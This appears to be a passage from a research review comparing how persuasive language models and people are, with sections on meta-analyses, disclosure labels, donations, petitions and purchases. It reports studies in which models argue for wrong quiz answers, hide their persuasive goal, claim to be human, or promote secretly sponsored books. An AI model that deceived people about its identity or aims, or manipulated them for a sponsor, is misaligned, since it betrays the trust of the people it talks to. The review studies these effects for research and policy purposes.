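People did react to falsehoods in the quiz, where they sometimes knew the answer. In Liu and colleagues' study, some listeners stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Their average compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before this happened to 60.5% afterwards. Compliance with human persuaders did not change significantly after the same experience. Knowing the answer seems to have made listeners more cautious about Claude's later claims, but a listener who hears 37 claims about pensions or museum law will seldom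 know enough to catch the false ones.

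## Why do some comparisons find no difference?

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (*Scientific Reports*, December 2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel combined the results of seven studies and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and people. An experiment may find no difference because the two are equally persuasive, because it was too small to detect a difference, or because the people compared with the model weren't trying to persuade anyone.

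### The pooled result

Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for experiments that directly compared how persuasive models and people are. They screened 112 papers, read 49 in full and kept seven, which provided 12 estimates from 17,422 participants.

The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary), with a slight correction for small samples. A positive value here means the model did better. The pooled value was 0.02 (95% CI −0.05 to 0.09, P = 0.53). If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a half-point lead for models, with an interval from about 1 point in people's favour to about 2 points in the models' favour.

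The near-zero average combines studies with very different results. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which means that 76% of the variation among the studies' estimates is beyond what chance would produce. The pooled figure is therefore an average of differing effects, and it depends heavily on which studies were included.

The search ended on 22 May 2025, so it missed all the experiments with expert persuaders. Few of the 12 estimates concern dialogue between people.

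| Comparison | Estimates | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a model or a live person | 3 | 1,308 |
| Conversation with a model, or a video of a person | 2 | 8,411 |
| Written messages, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | 5 | 6,969 |
| Written messages, GPT-4 | 2 | 734 |

Only 7.5% of the participants were in an experiment with live human persuaders. Those experiments produced three estimates, one from the quiz with Claude and two from the GPT-4 debates, with and without personal data.

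Most of the written messages came from models that were already old when the meta-analysis appeared. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) supplied two of the estimates, and its experiments ran in late 2022, according to a summary from Stanford Sociology. Laypeople wrote the human messages, so the tie shows that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote about as persuasively as ordinary people. Two other estimates, for GPT-3's messages about vaccination, use readers' ratings of how effective each message seemed, not changes in their opinions.

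Hölbling and colleagues also tested whether the type of model, the topic or the format (conversation or single message) might explain why the studies disagree. None made a significant difference on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In this combined analysis, models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages.

The researchers warn that the combined analysis may overfit, describing accidents of these studies instead of a general pattern. There is good reason to think so, because the analysis estimates six numbers from only seven studies and ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4. Its coefficients for a quiz conversation with Claude add up to a g of −0.07, a slight human lead, although Claude was clearly ahead of people in the only such quiz.

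No later meta-analysis appears to have added the 2026 experiments. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, apparently an earlier version of the same review, covers eight studies and gives a g of 0.01. An older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang included 121 experiments on AI communicators of many kinds, from newscasters to live chat agents. They found no difference from people in effects on attitudes or behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

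### Chatbots against videos

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports the two conversational estimates with the most participants. In both, the human side was a recording that could not reply.

The first experiment had 5,198 participants from Prolific. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he thought undocumented immigrants should be eligible for cheaper in-state college tuition. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the same policy. The researchers chose the teacher's video because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. Compared with a group that watched an unrelated video, support rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale after the chat and by 0.35 points after the teacher's video.

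The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The advertisements were slightly more persuasive, by 0.06 points on the five-point scale (P = 0.02), but the share of people who supported each policy was practically the same.

These results can help a campaign choose between a chatbot and an advertisement, but they can't show whether a person would do better or worse than a model in conversation. A video has a face and a voice, which a stranger typing in a chat window lacks, but it can't answer objections as the stranger can.

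Claude's instructions may also have made it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues used training materials from earlier canvassing research to instruct it to listen actively, show compassion and build rapport, and it wrote only about 50 words per turn. In the study of 19 models, models told to use a similar listening technique were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade.

Three members of the team, Chen, Kalla and Le, later ran a similar comparison with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). In its immigration experiment, four models raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. In the first experiment of 2025, the teacher's video and Claude had each raised it by about 13 points. The effect of the human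 videos hardly changed between the two experiments, while the models' effect grew by about half.

The chats had changed in several ways at once. The models were newer, no longer had the canvassing instructions, and wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, up from 258. In a random half of the chats, the models were told to rely on information, but overall these chats were no more persuasive than those in which the models were simply told to persuade. The instruction to rely on information therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but any of the other changes could.

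The researchers also planned a comparison on the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. They used the human result from their 2025 experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The models led, 13.6 points to 5.9, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers had not randomly assigned participants to the models or the video.

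### The Telegram experiment

Havin and Kleinman (2025) also found no difference in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, an experiment with live human partners. It took place entirely in Hebrew, partly on the messaging app Telegram. They first asked 46 people 20 controversial yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, then kept the five that divided people most and that people answered most confidently. These included whether to tax food high in saturated fat and whether the courts have too much power relative to the government.

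The 200 participants answered the five questions, then either discussed them with a partner on Telegram or read five paragraphs by a single author. The partner or author was either a person or a bot based on GPT-4, and the researchers told participants in advance which it was. Each of the four groups had 50 people. The participants then answered the questions again. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

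| Partner or author | Conversation | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 bot | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| Person | 23.6% | 21.2% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, and Havin and Kleinman conclude that neither the partner nor the format mattered. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Each group gave 250 answers, of which 59 changed after conversations with people and 48 after conversations with the bot, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 points in people's favour to about 3 points in the bot's favour.

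The uncertainty is larger than it would be if every answer were independent, because one participant's five answers are related, and so are the answers of two people who talked to each other. The researchers would have needed at least 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.4 points. The order was reversed in two smaller pilot experiments, where 23.6% of answers changed after a chat with the bot and 21% after a chat with a person.

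The outcome is also a poor measure of persuasion because the researchers counted every changed answer, including those of participants who had agreed with their partner and then switched to the opposite view. Suppose participants discuss 100 answers with a bot and 100 with a person, and agree with their partner at the start on half of each set. After talking to the bot, they change 17 of the 50 answers on which they disagreed and 2 of the 50 on which they agreed. After talking to a person, they change 15 and 9. Counting every change puts people ahead by 24 to 19, although the bot moved more answers toward its own view and fewer away from it.

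These numbers are invented, but Havin and Kleinman do report that disagreement prompted changes especially often in conversations and with bots. A fairer comparison would use only questions on which the two sides disagreed at the start. If such a question is yes-or-no, anyone who changes their answer adopts their partner's original one.

Havin and Kleinman also had no control group. They treat the change in each group as significant because its confidence interval excludes zero. But some people answer differently when asked again, so the share of changed answers would be above zero even if nobody had been persuaded.

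Havin and Kleinman asked the human partners only to cover all five topics and to stop when they felt they had discussed them enough, so these people may not have been arguing at all. The bot had a made-up name and occupation, a randomly chosen opinion on each question, and instructions to be assertive, use examples and acknowledge counterarguments. A second model then shortened each of the bot's messages and matched them to the participant's style. The shortening probably removed most of the advantage that a model gets from writing more.

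Havin and Kleinman also cite Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to support their conclusion. They label these BF10, which normally means the probability of the data if there is a difference divided by the probability if there is none, so a value above 1 favours a difference. They report a BF10 of 3.42 for the comparison between the two kinds of conversation and values of up to 13.41 for the other comparisons, yet they interpret them all as evidence of no difference.

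The BF10 label is almost certainly the wrong way round. A true BF10 would tend to rise with the size of the gap, but here the highest value belongs to the smallest gap (0.8 points, between the bot's conversations and its paragraphs) and the lowest value to the largest gap (4.4 points). The interpretation is therefore probably right, but the evidence for the two kinds of conversation is modest. With a factor of 3.42 in favour of no difference, someone who started at even odds would end up with a 77% probability that there is no difference.

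### Debates judged by onlookers

Belluzzo and colleagues found a tie between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced debaters. In 100 Oxford-style debates, the model won 51.2% of the time, and its average score ranked 6th among the 21 competitors. The percentage probably counts the verdicts of all five raters in each debate (256 out of 500), because 100 debates can't produce 51.2% if each is simply won or lost. If so, the margin of error is at least 4 percentage points either way, and up to 10 if the raters of a debate usually agreed.

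Llama generally scored higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. Its advantage was therefore mostly in presentation, which may impress a judge more than it persuades someone with a firm opinion.

Judging a debate differs from changing one's mind in a conversation. An onlooker hears both sides, so the debaters' strong arguments can cancel each other out. The win rate would be near 50% whether both speakers were brilliant or both were dull. Onlookers also can't raise their main doubt and get an answer, as a listener in a private chat can.

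Belluzzo and colleagues recorded the raters' own opinions before and after each debate. These opinions tended to shift towards the side the rater named as the winner, whether that was Llama or a person. The direction of this relationship is unclear, since raters may name a side as the winner because they have come to agree with it.

The format may also suit human experts better than a private chat does, because it rewards rebuttal. That might help to explain why debaters were about as persuasive as Llama 3.1 but less persuasive than models in one-to-one policy chats. Another possible explanation is that Llama 3.1 was older than most of the models in those chats.

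### What could explain the pattern

The next table lists the dialogue studies in which the human side took part live.

| Study | Model | Human side | Message length | What listeners knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without personal data | Prolific participants on flat pay | One or two sentences per stage, less than people wrote | Not told | No significant difference |
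| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 with personal data | Prolific participants on flat pay | One or two sentences per stage, less than people wrote | Not told | Model ahead |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prolific participants competing for bonuses | Model 29 words, people 13 | Told it could be either | Model ahead |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, unrestricted | Several models, up to 2026 | Laypeople, tournament winners, debaters and canvassers | Models 294 words, debaters 54 | Not told | Models ahead |
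| Hackenburg and colleagues, slowed down | Several models, up to 2026 | Coached debaters | Models 55 words, debaters 59 | Not told | Even |
| Havin and Kleinman | GPT-4 | Participants not asked to persuade | No limit, but a second model shortened the bot's messages | Told | No significant difference |
| Belluzzo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | Experienced debaters | Six turns per debate | Raters saw anonymized debates | Even |

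Differences in message length could explain most of these results. Models were more persuasive than people in both studies where they wrote much more, and the experiments that kept the models' messages short found no difference. The result for GPT-4 with personal data is the only exception to this pattern.

Of the comparisons that found no difference, only the one between slowed-down models and coached debaters is good evidence that the two are equally persuasive. Its estimate is precise, and the same experiment showed that unrestricted models were more persuasive. The estimate for GPT-4 without personal data is too imprecise to rule out an advantage for the model.

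Comparing the other studies can't separate the possible causes. The Telegram experiment differed from the quiz in its model, language, outcome measure, message length and disclosure, and in whether the human partners had any reason to persuade. Any of these differences could have removed the model's lead, or the experiment could have been too small to detect one, with 50 people per group. The effect of a model's age is just as hard to isolate, because the newer models in these studies usually wrote more.

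Researchers could separate the effect of a model's age from that of message length by testing an old and a new model against the same human persuaders, each using both short and long messages. The effect of disclosure is easier to isolate, because researchers can tell some listeners that their partner is a machine and leave everything else about the conversation unchanged.

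## Does it matter whether listeners know they are talking to a machine?

Several research teams have told some people that they were talking to a machine and told others something different, while the same model wrote every message. These experiments rarely include human persuaders, but they help show whether a model's lead over people depends on what listeners think they are talking to. Listeners might distrust a machine and dismiss its arguments, or they might find it easier to concede to a machine than to a person.

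### What "blind" can mean

In a single-blind experiment, listeners may still guess whether their partner is a person or a machine. In a stricter sense, an experiment is blind only if they guess no better than chance, and how well they guess depends on how the partner writes.

Neither kind of blinding isolates the effect of believing that one's partner is a machine. Listeners who talk to a model read different messages from those who talk to a person, and they are also more likely to hold that belief. If they change their minds more, either the messages or the belief could be the reason.

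To separate the effect of knowing that a speaker is a machine from the effect of what it says, researchers have to randomize what they tell listeners. They can have everyone talk to the same model, telling a random half that it is a machine and the rest that it is a person. Any difference in persuasion beyond chance then comes from what listeners were told. The method works only if listeners in both groups believe what they are told.

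### Guesses in the GPT-4 debates

Salvi and colleagues did not randomize how the opponent was described, but they recorded participants' guesses about whether it was a person or a machine. They told participants to concentrate on being persuasive and not on spotting a machine. About 75% of those who had debated GPT-4 recognized it as a machine, but only 52.0% of those who had debated a person recognized their opponent as human (95% CI 47.3% to 56.7%), which is no better than chance.

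The 75% figure overstates how many participants could tell that GPT-4 was an AI, because some must have guessed correctly. Participants with human opponents answered "AI" 48% of the time. If those who couldn't recognize GPT-4 answered "AI" at the same rate, then only about 52% truly recognized it, and lucky guesses by 48% of the others bring the total to 75%.

Participants who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's side, with 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement (95% CI 3.0% to 83.3%, P = 0.03). This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the guesses at random. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to accept partly losing a debate when their opponent isn't human. But they also point out that participants may have suspected an AI because the arguments were so well written, in which case good arguments would explain both the agreement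 and the guess.

Differences in whether participants guessed they were talking to an AI probably explain little of personalized GPT-4's lead, which fell only from 81.2% to 70.2% (95% CI 17.8% to 146.0%) when the researchers compared participants who had made the same guess. The adjustment is imperfect because, if a good argument makes someone guess "AI", holding the guess constant also removes part of the argument's effect.

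A later paper, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence that listeners' guesses about whether they are talking to an AI have little effect on persuasion. In its fourth experiment, participants discussed reasoning questions with an adviser, and trusted a model's advice 83% of the time and a person's 65% of the time. They recognized the model in 94% of cases and took the human adviser for an AI in 53%. The human advisers were about equally persuasive whether or not participants took them for an AI. This comparison includes only participants who talked to people, so differences between human and machine writing could not distort it, but the guesses were not randomly assigned.

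### How other experiments handled identity

Liu and colleagues told every listener in the quiz that their partner might be a person or an AI, so the difference in compliance can't come from different instructions. It could still come partly from what listeners guessed about their partner, since they formed their own opinions over ten conversations. The result also applies to listeners who had been warned, and a model that nobody suspects might be more or less persuasive.

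In the 2026 expert studies, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell listeners who their partner was or ask who they thought it was. The studies therefore show what happens when a campaign uses a model without announcing it, but not how many listeners noticed. Most probably did, given how much and how quickly the unrestricted models wrote. In a later experiment by other researchers, who gave the model similar instructions, at least 98% of listeners knew they were talking to an AI even when nobody had told them.

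Havin and Kleinman told participants in the Telegram study whether their partner was a bot or a person because they feared that people who discovered a bot halfway through would lose interest. Disclosure makes the study more relevant to places where the law requires chatbots to identify themselves. But the bot differed from the human partners in both its messages and its label, and these could have had opposite effects. If the bot argued better than people but its label made it less persuasive, the result could be the same as if it argued equally well and the label had no effect.

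### Randomized labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels on written messages. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, so that the messages would have a chance to persuade. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author.

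The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 percentage points. They were 1.0 point less persuasive when labeled as AI-written than when labeled as human-written, but the difference was not significant (95% CI −2.9 to 0.8). About nine in ten readers believed the human label, and even more believed the AI label, so the labels did change readers' beliefs about authorship. When the researchers excluded readers who doubted the label, the gap grew to 1.8 points and narrowly missed significance (P = 0.06). A small penalty for AI authorship is therefore plausible. The penalty was clearer among older readers, at 3.1 points.

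*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes less favourable reactions to AI labels. In one experiment, people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a person as the author. In another, people liked GPT-3's vaccine messages less when they thought the messages came from an AI rather than a health authority. In a third, revealing AI authorship made the source seem less competent but didn't reduce people's intention to follow the advice, which suggests that people can judge a source harshly without resisting its arguments.

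Labels might matter more in conversation, where a listener has to concede a point to someone. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. GPT-4o then argued against the belief in a two-round chat. The researchers introduced GPT-4o to some listeners as an AI and to others as an "expert", and varied whether it wrote in a neutral or a human-like tone.

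Neither the AI label nor the tone made a significant difference. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and in the other beliefs by about 5. There were good reasons to expect the label to help. A model belongs to no party or region, so people may be less suspicious of partisan motives in its arguments, and they can admit doubt to it in private without social consequences.

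This experiment changed listeners' beliefs about their partner less thoroughly than the one by Gallegos and colleagues. An "expert" need not be human, and only 45% of listeners in the "expert" group clearly described their partner as a person in their final comments. Another 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Removing those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. That figure comes from testing the label, the tone and all their interactions together, so it exaggerates the evidence about the label alone.

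Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected the AI label to help with a more personal subject and found the opposite. They recruited people in Britain and the United States with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with each person against a conspiracy theory that person believed. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The model followed the same instructions in both groups, including a step that made its replies sound human.

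Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by 13.0 points with a human label, a difference of 5.9 points (95% CI 2.6 to 9.2). Which of the three people Claude claimed to be made no difference. Listeners also saw the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom of choice. In a mediation analysis, perceived neutrality accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the AI and human labels. However, listeners rated neutrality after the conversation, so they may have called their partner neutral because they had come to agree.

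The gap may be overstated because the researchers excluded 87 people who suspected that their human partner was not real, roughly a third of those who had received a human label, but made no equivalent exclusion in the AI group. Those who remained may have been more trusting and therefore easier to persuade. Including the excluded people would reduce the gap from 5.9 points to about 4.0 if they had moved only as much as the AI group did, and to about 1.7 if they had not moved at all.

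Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' because health matters more to people personally, or because people have become warier of chatbots. The supposed human's status probably doesn't explain the difference, since a human label would be expected to help an expert more than a student. The human label also came with a backstory and artificial delays, so the two groups differed in slightly more than the label.

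### A label that adds nothing

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults. Each discussed one of 60 policy issues for two to six turns with a version of GPT-5.6 instructed to persuade with facts and hide its goal. The researchers randomly assigned listeners to see no notice, a prominent "AI-generated" label, or the same label with a description that quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to conceal its purpose.

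Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 with it. After adjustment for other differences, the label's effect was 0.1 points (90% CI −2.0 to 2.1). This estimate is precise, but we can learn little from it about how believing you are talking to a machine affects persuasion, because the label changed almost nobody's belief. Between 98% and 99% of listeners in every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. The experiment shows that this kind of label doesn't reduce persuasion among listeners who already know they are talking to a machine.

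When the notice described the chatbot's purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as with the label alone. Listeners wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice, so they had not simply given up on the conversation. They reported arguing back more in their heads and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported harsher penalties for it.

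Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the description made the chatbot less persuasive. Telling listeners that it was instructed to hide its goal may have reduced persuasion more than telling them the goal. The experiment also had no human persuaders, and a canvasser might lose just as much influence by handing the listener a copy of such instructions. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that disclosing a persuader's purpose would remove a model's advantage over people. In the GPT-4 debates, participants knew that their opponent was arguing against them, and personalized GPT-4 was still more persuasive than people.

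*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* gives another example of information that matters more than the word "AI". The model was less persuasive when listeners perceived it as politically biased. Listeners who received the stronger of two treatments also rated the model as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and became less willing to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions. This study and the experiment on hidden goals both gave listeners a reason to doubt the particular model they were talking to, which a label identifying the partner only as a machine does not do.

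| Experiment | Task | Labels compared | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Written messages about policy | AI or human expert | −1.0 pp (95% CI −2.9 to 0.8) |
| Boissin and colleagues | Chats about conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs | AI or "expert" | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Chats about COVID-19 conspiracy theories | AI or a person | −5.9 points (95% CI −9.2 to −2.6) |
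| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chats about policy | AI or no label | +0.1 points (90% CI −2.0 to 2.1) |

None of these experiments found that people are more easily persuaded when they think they are talking to a machine. The only support is the correlation in the GPT-4 debates, which has other explanations. The evidence that an AI label weakens persuasion is also limited, since it comes mainly from one experiment on an unusually sensitive subject. Hackenburg and colleagues also see only weak evidence that audiences will come to dismiss arguments they recognize as machine-made.

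### Could the belief explain the models' lead?

A rough calculation shows how much listeners' beliefs about whether they were talking to a machine could have affected the expert studies. Suppose that 99% of the listeners who talked to a model thought it was a machine, as in the experiment on notices, and that 50% of those who talked to a person thought the person was a machine, as in the debates. The belief would then be 49 percentage points more common among the models' listeners, so it could shift the comparison between models and people by 49% of its effect on a single listener.

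If believing that a partner is a machine lowered persuasion by 5.9 points, as in the experiment on COVID-19, it would have reduced the models' lead over the debaters by about 2.9 points, and the models would have argued even better than the results suggest. To explain the whole lead of 4.6 points, the belief would have to raise persuasion by more than 9 points. That is more than the debaters' entire effect and far above 0.8 points, the largest increase within the interval that Gallegos and colleagues found. This calculation assumes that the belief has the same effect whether the persuader is a person or a model, which nobody has tested. But the assumption would have to be badly wrong for the belief to account for the lead.

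### Sales and donations

An older study of sales calls found a much larger effect of disclosure. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) covered more than 6,200 customers, who received calls from either human workers or a chatbot that long predates current models. The chatbot sold about as much as proficient workers when it did not identify itself, but purchases fell by about 80% when it said at the start that it was a chatbot.

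Donations may also depend on who seems to be asking, though the early evidence is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned one of two identities to their donation chatbot, which also predates current models. They report that the identity people perceived significantly affected donations and how competent, confident, warm and sincere the chatbot seemed. But people were guessing at the identity, as in the GPT-4 debates, so this result doesn't establish that a label would change how much people give.

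Telling listeners that they are talking to a machine could plausibly matter more for a sale or a donation than for an argument about policy. A buyer has to rely on the seller's word about the product and risks money, while a listener can judge a reason for raising the pension age without trusting whoever gives it, and loses nothing by agreeing. People also find it much more awkward to refuse a person who asks for help than to refuse a machine.

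Customers can also hang up, whereas the listeners in the policy experiment had agreed to take part for pay and had to complete at least two rounds of the chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their design can't show whether a notice would stop people from starting a conversation. A notice could ruin a sales campaign by driving customers away, even if the arguments remained just as persuasive to those who stayed.

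To compare models and people fairly, researchers would need to randomize both who does the persuading and what listeners are told about their partner. Some listeners would talk to a model and others to a person, and half of each group would be told that their partner was a machine. None of the experiments with current models did this. The design would show whether people lose as much persuasiveness as models do when listeners think they are machines. Listeners already mistake people for machines about half the time. Repeating the experiment with policy arguments and with requests for money would test whether the label matters more when agreeing costs the listener something.

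## Do the effects reach behaviour, and do they last?

Most of the experiments described so far measure what listeners say they think a few minutes after a conversation. Charities and campaigns want people to act, often weeks later, and a change in stated opinion doesn't necessarily lead to action.

Moving a slider takes a listener almost no effort, whereas acting takes money, time or a signature on a petition. Suppose one listener's support for a proposal rises from 20 to 40 out of 100. This large change raises the average rating, but she still opposes the proposal and won't sign a petition for it. Another listener was at 90 from the start and signs because someone finally asked him to, so the average doesn't change. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. A model could be better than people at one and no better at the other.

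### Donations to Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour directly in the last of their four experiments with experts. Each of 2,888 listeners had a single text chat, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers randomly assigned 1,528 of them to chat with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 to chat with one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 to chat with a model about a neutral topic.

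The cause was familiar to the canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, which raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers' pay and prizes were the same as in the policy experiment. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in the team's earlier research on political action.

Compared with the control group, listeners gave 21.3 percentage points more of the £1 bonus after talking to Claude (95% CI 16.6 to 26.0) and 6.6 points more after talking to a canvasser (95% CI 1.5 to 11.6). Listeners who talked to Claude gave an average of 14.7p more than those who talked to a canvasser (95% CI 11.3 to 18.1).

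Dividing 21.3 by 6.6 gives 3.2, so Claude was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio compares the extra money each raised over the control group, not total donations. The control group also gave something, so the ratio of total donations depends on how much listeners would have given anyway.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report that Claude raised the share of listeners who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did (95% CI 2.6 to 9.5), and the average gift among donors by 12.9p more (95% CI 10.0 to 15.8). The table shows how these results relate. Its first three rows use invented levels, chosen to match the published differences, and the last row gives the real results.

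| | Control | Canvassers | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who give (invented) | – | 80% | 86% |
| Average gift per donor (invented) | – | 60p | 72.9p |
| Average gift per listener (invented) | 41.4p | 48.0p | 62.7p |
| Gain over control (real) | – | 6.6p | 21.3p |

In this example Claude raises 31% more money than the canvassers, although its gain over the control group is 3.2 times theirs. Few other starting levels would fit, because no more than 100% of listeners can give and nobody can give more than £1. If the published estimates behave like simple averages, Claude raised between about a quarter and a half more in total than the canvassers.

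Most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts. In the example, the six extra donors per hundred listeners account for 3.6p of the 14.7p lead, and larger gifts account for the other 11.1p. The difference in gift size is harder to interpret than the overall result because the donors in the two groups differ. Claude persuaded some listeners who would have given a canvasser nothing, and if they gave small amounts, they lowered Claude's average gift.

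The ratio of 3.2 is also much less certain than the 14.7p lead. With only 341 people in the control group, the canvassers' gain could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. Judging from the published intervals, the true ratio could be between about 2 and 11.

It is unclear why Claude raised more. Listeners rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging donations, and Claude scored higher on all of them. The largest difference, 15.0 points, was for helping listeners make a concrete plan to act. The difference was only 10.3 points for what donations achieve, which was the focus of Claude's instructions. As in the policy experiments, listeners may also have given higher ratings because they had been persuaded. The experiment had no slowed-down version of Claude, so it can't show whether writing more mattered as much for donations as it seems to have for opinions about policy.

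### Petitions

The team had reason to test donations separately, because two experiments with 14,779 British adults found that the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most action (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). In these experiments, models tried to persuade each person to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate page and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

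Compared with a neutral chat, conversations with a model raised the share of listeners who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, listeners also gave the organization about 8p more of their bonus. This is well below the 21.3p that Claude later raised for Save the Children, but the models here were told to seek signatures, not donations.

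Neither experiment had human persuaders. The researchers note that the effects they found are as large as, and often larger than, those in earlier studies of petitions, including one of face-to-face canvassing. But those studies used different petitions and different people, so they can't replace a direct comparison with live canvassers.

The researchers estimated how much each version of the conversation changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their actions. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was significantly different from zero. These correlations compare versions of a conversation, not individuals, so they don't show that a person's opinion has no bearing on what that person does. They are also imprecise. With eight strategies,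 the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a strong positive one.

The results for particular strategies are better evidence. In the first experiment, telling models to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions, but both produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, the same instruction was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at collecting signatures.

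| Strategy in the second experiment | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 pp |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Building up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 pp |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 pp |

An exploratory analysis suggests a reason. Attitudes changed mainly among listeners who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among those who already did. Facts may help to persuade sceptics but be unnecessary for supporters who simply haven't signed yet.

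A model's lead over people in changing opinions may therefore not carry over to actions. In the policy experiments with experts, models gave large amounts of information, and their lead was greatest among listeners who initially disagreed. The petition evidence suggests that these listeners are the least likely to act. In the donation experiment, a model did better than people at getting donations, but the experiment covered only one charity, and the model used a strategy chosen for the purpose. No experiment has yet compared a model with live human persuaders at collecting signatures.

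### Purchases

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chat with one of five models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when the search page ranked those books near the top, and 26.8% of the time when a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally. When the chatbot had instructions to promote them, the figure rose to 61.2%. The persuasion therefore had a much larger effect than the chat format. The experiment had no human salespeople, and a bookseller with the same instructions might also have done much better than a search page.

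After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences were not significant. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine interest, because people who had merely gone along with it would have taken the money. But most participants in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. If participants cared that little about any of the books, the groups would also show no difference, and participants would be easy to steer. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points among people a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page.

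### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the listeners from all four experiments with experts to take a follow-up survey. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 listeners from the three policy experiments rated the same positions again. The table shows the effects relative to the control group. The immediate effects differ slightly from those reported earlier because they include only the conversations of listeners who returned.

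| | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |
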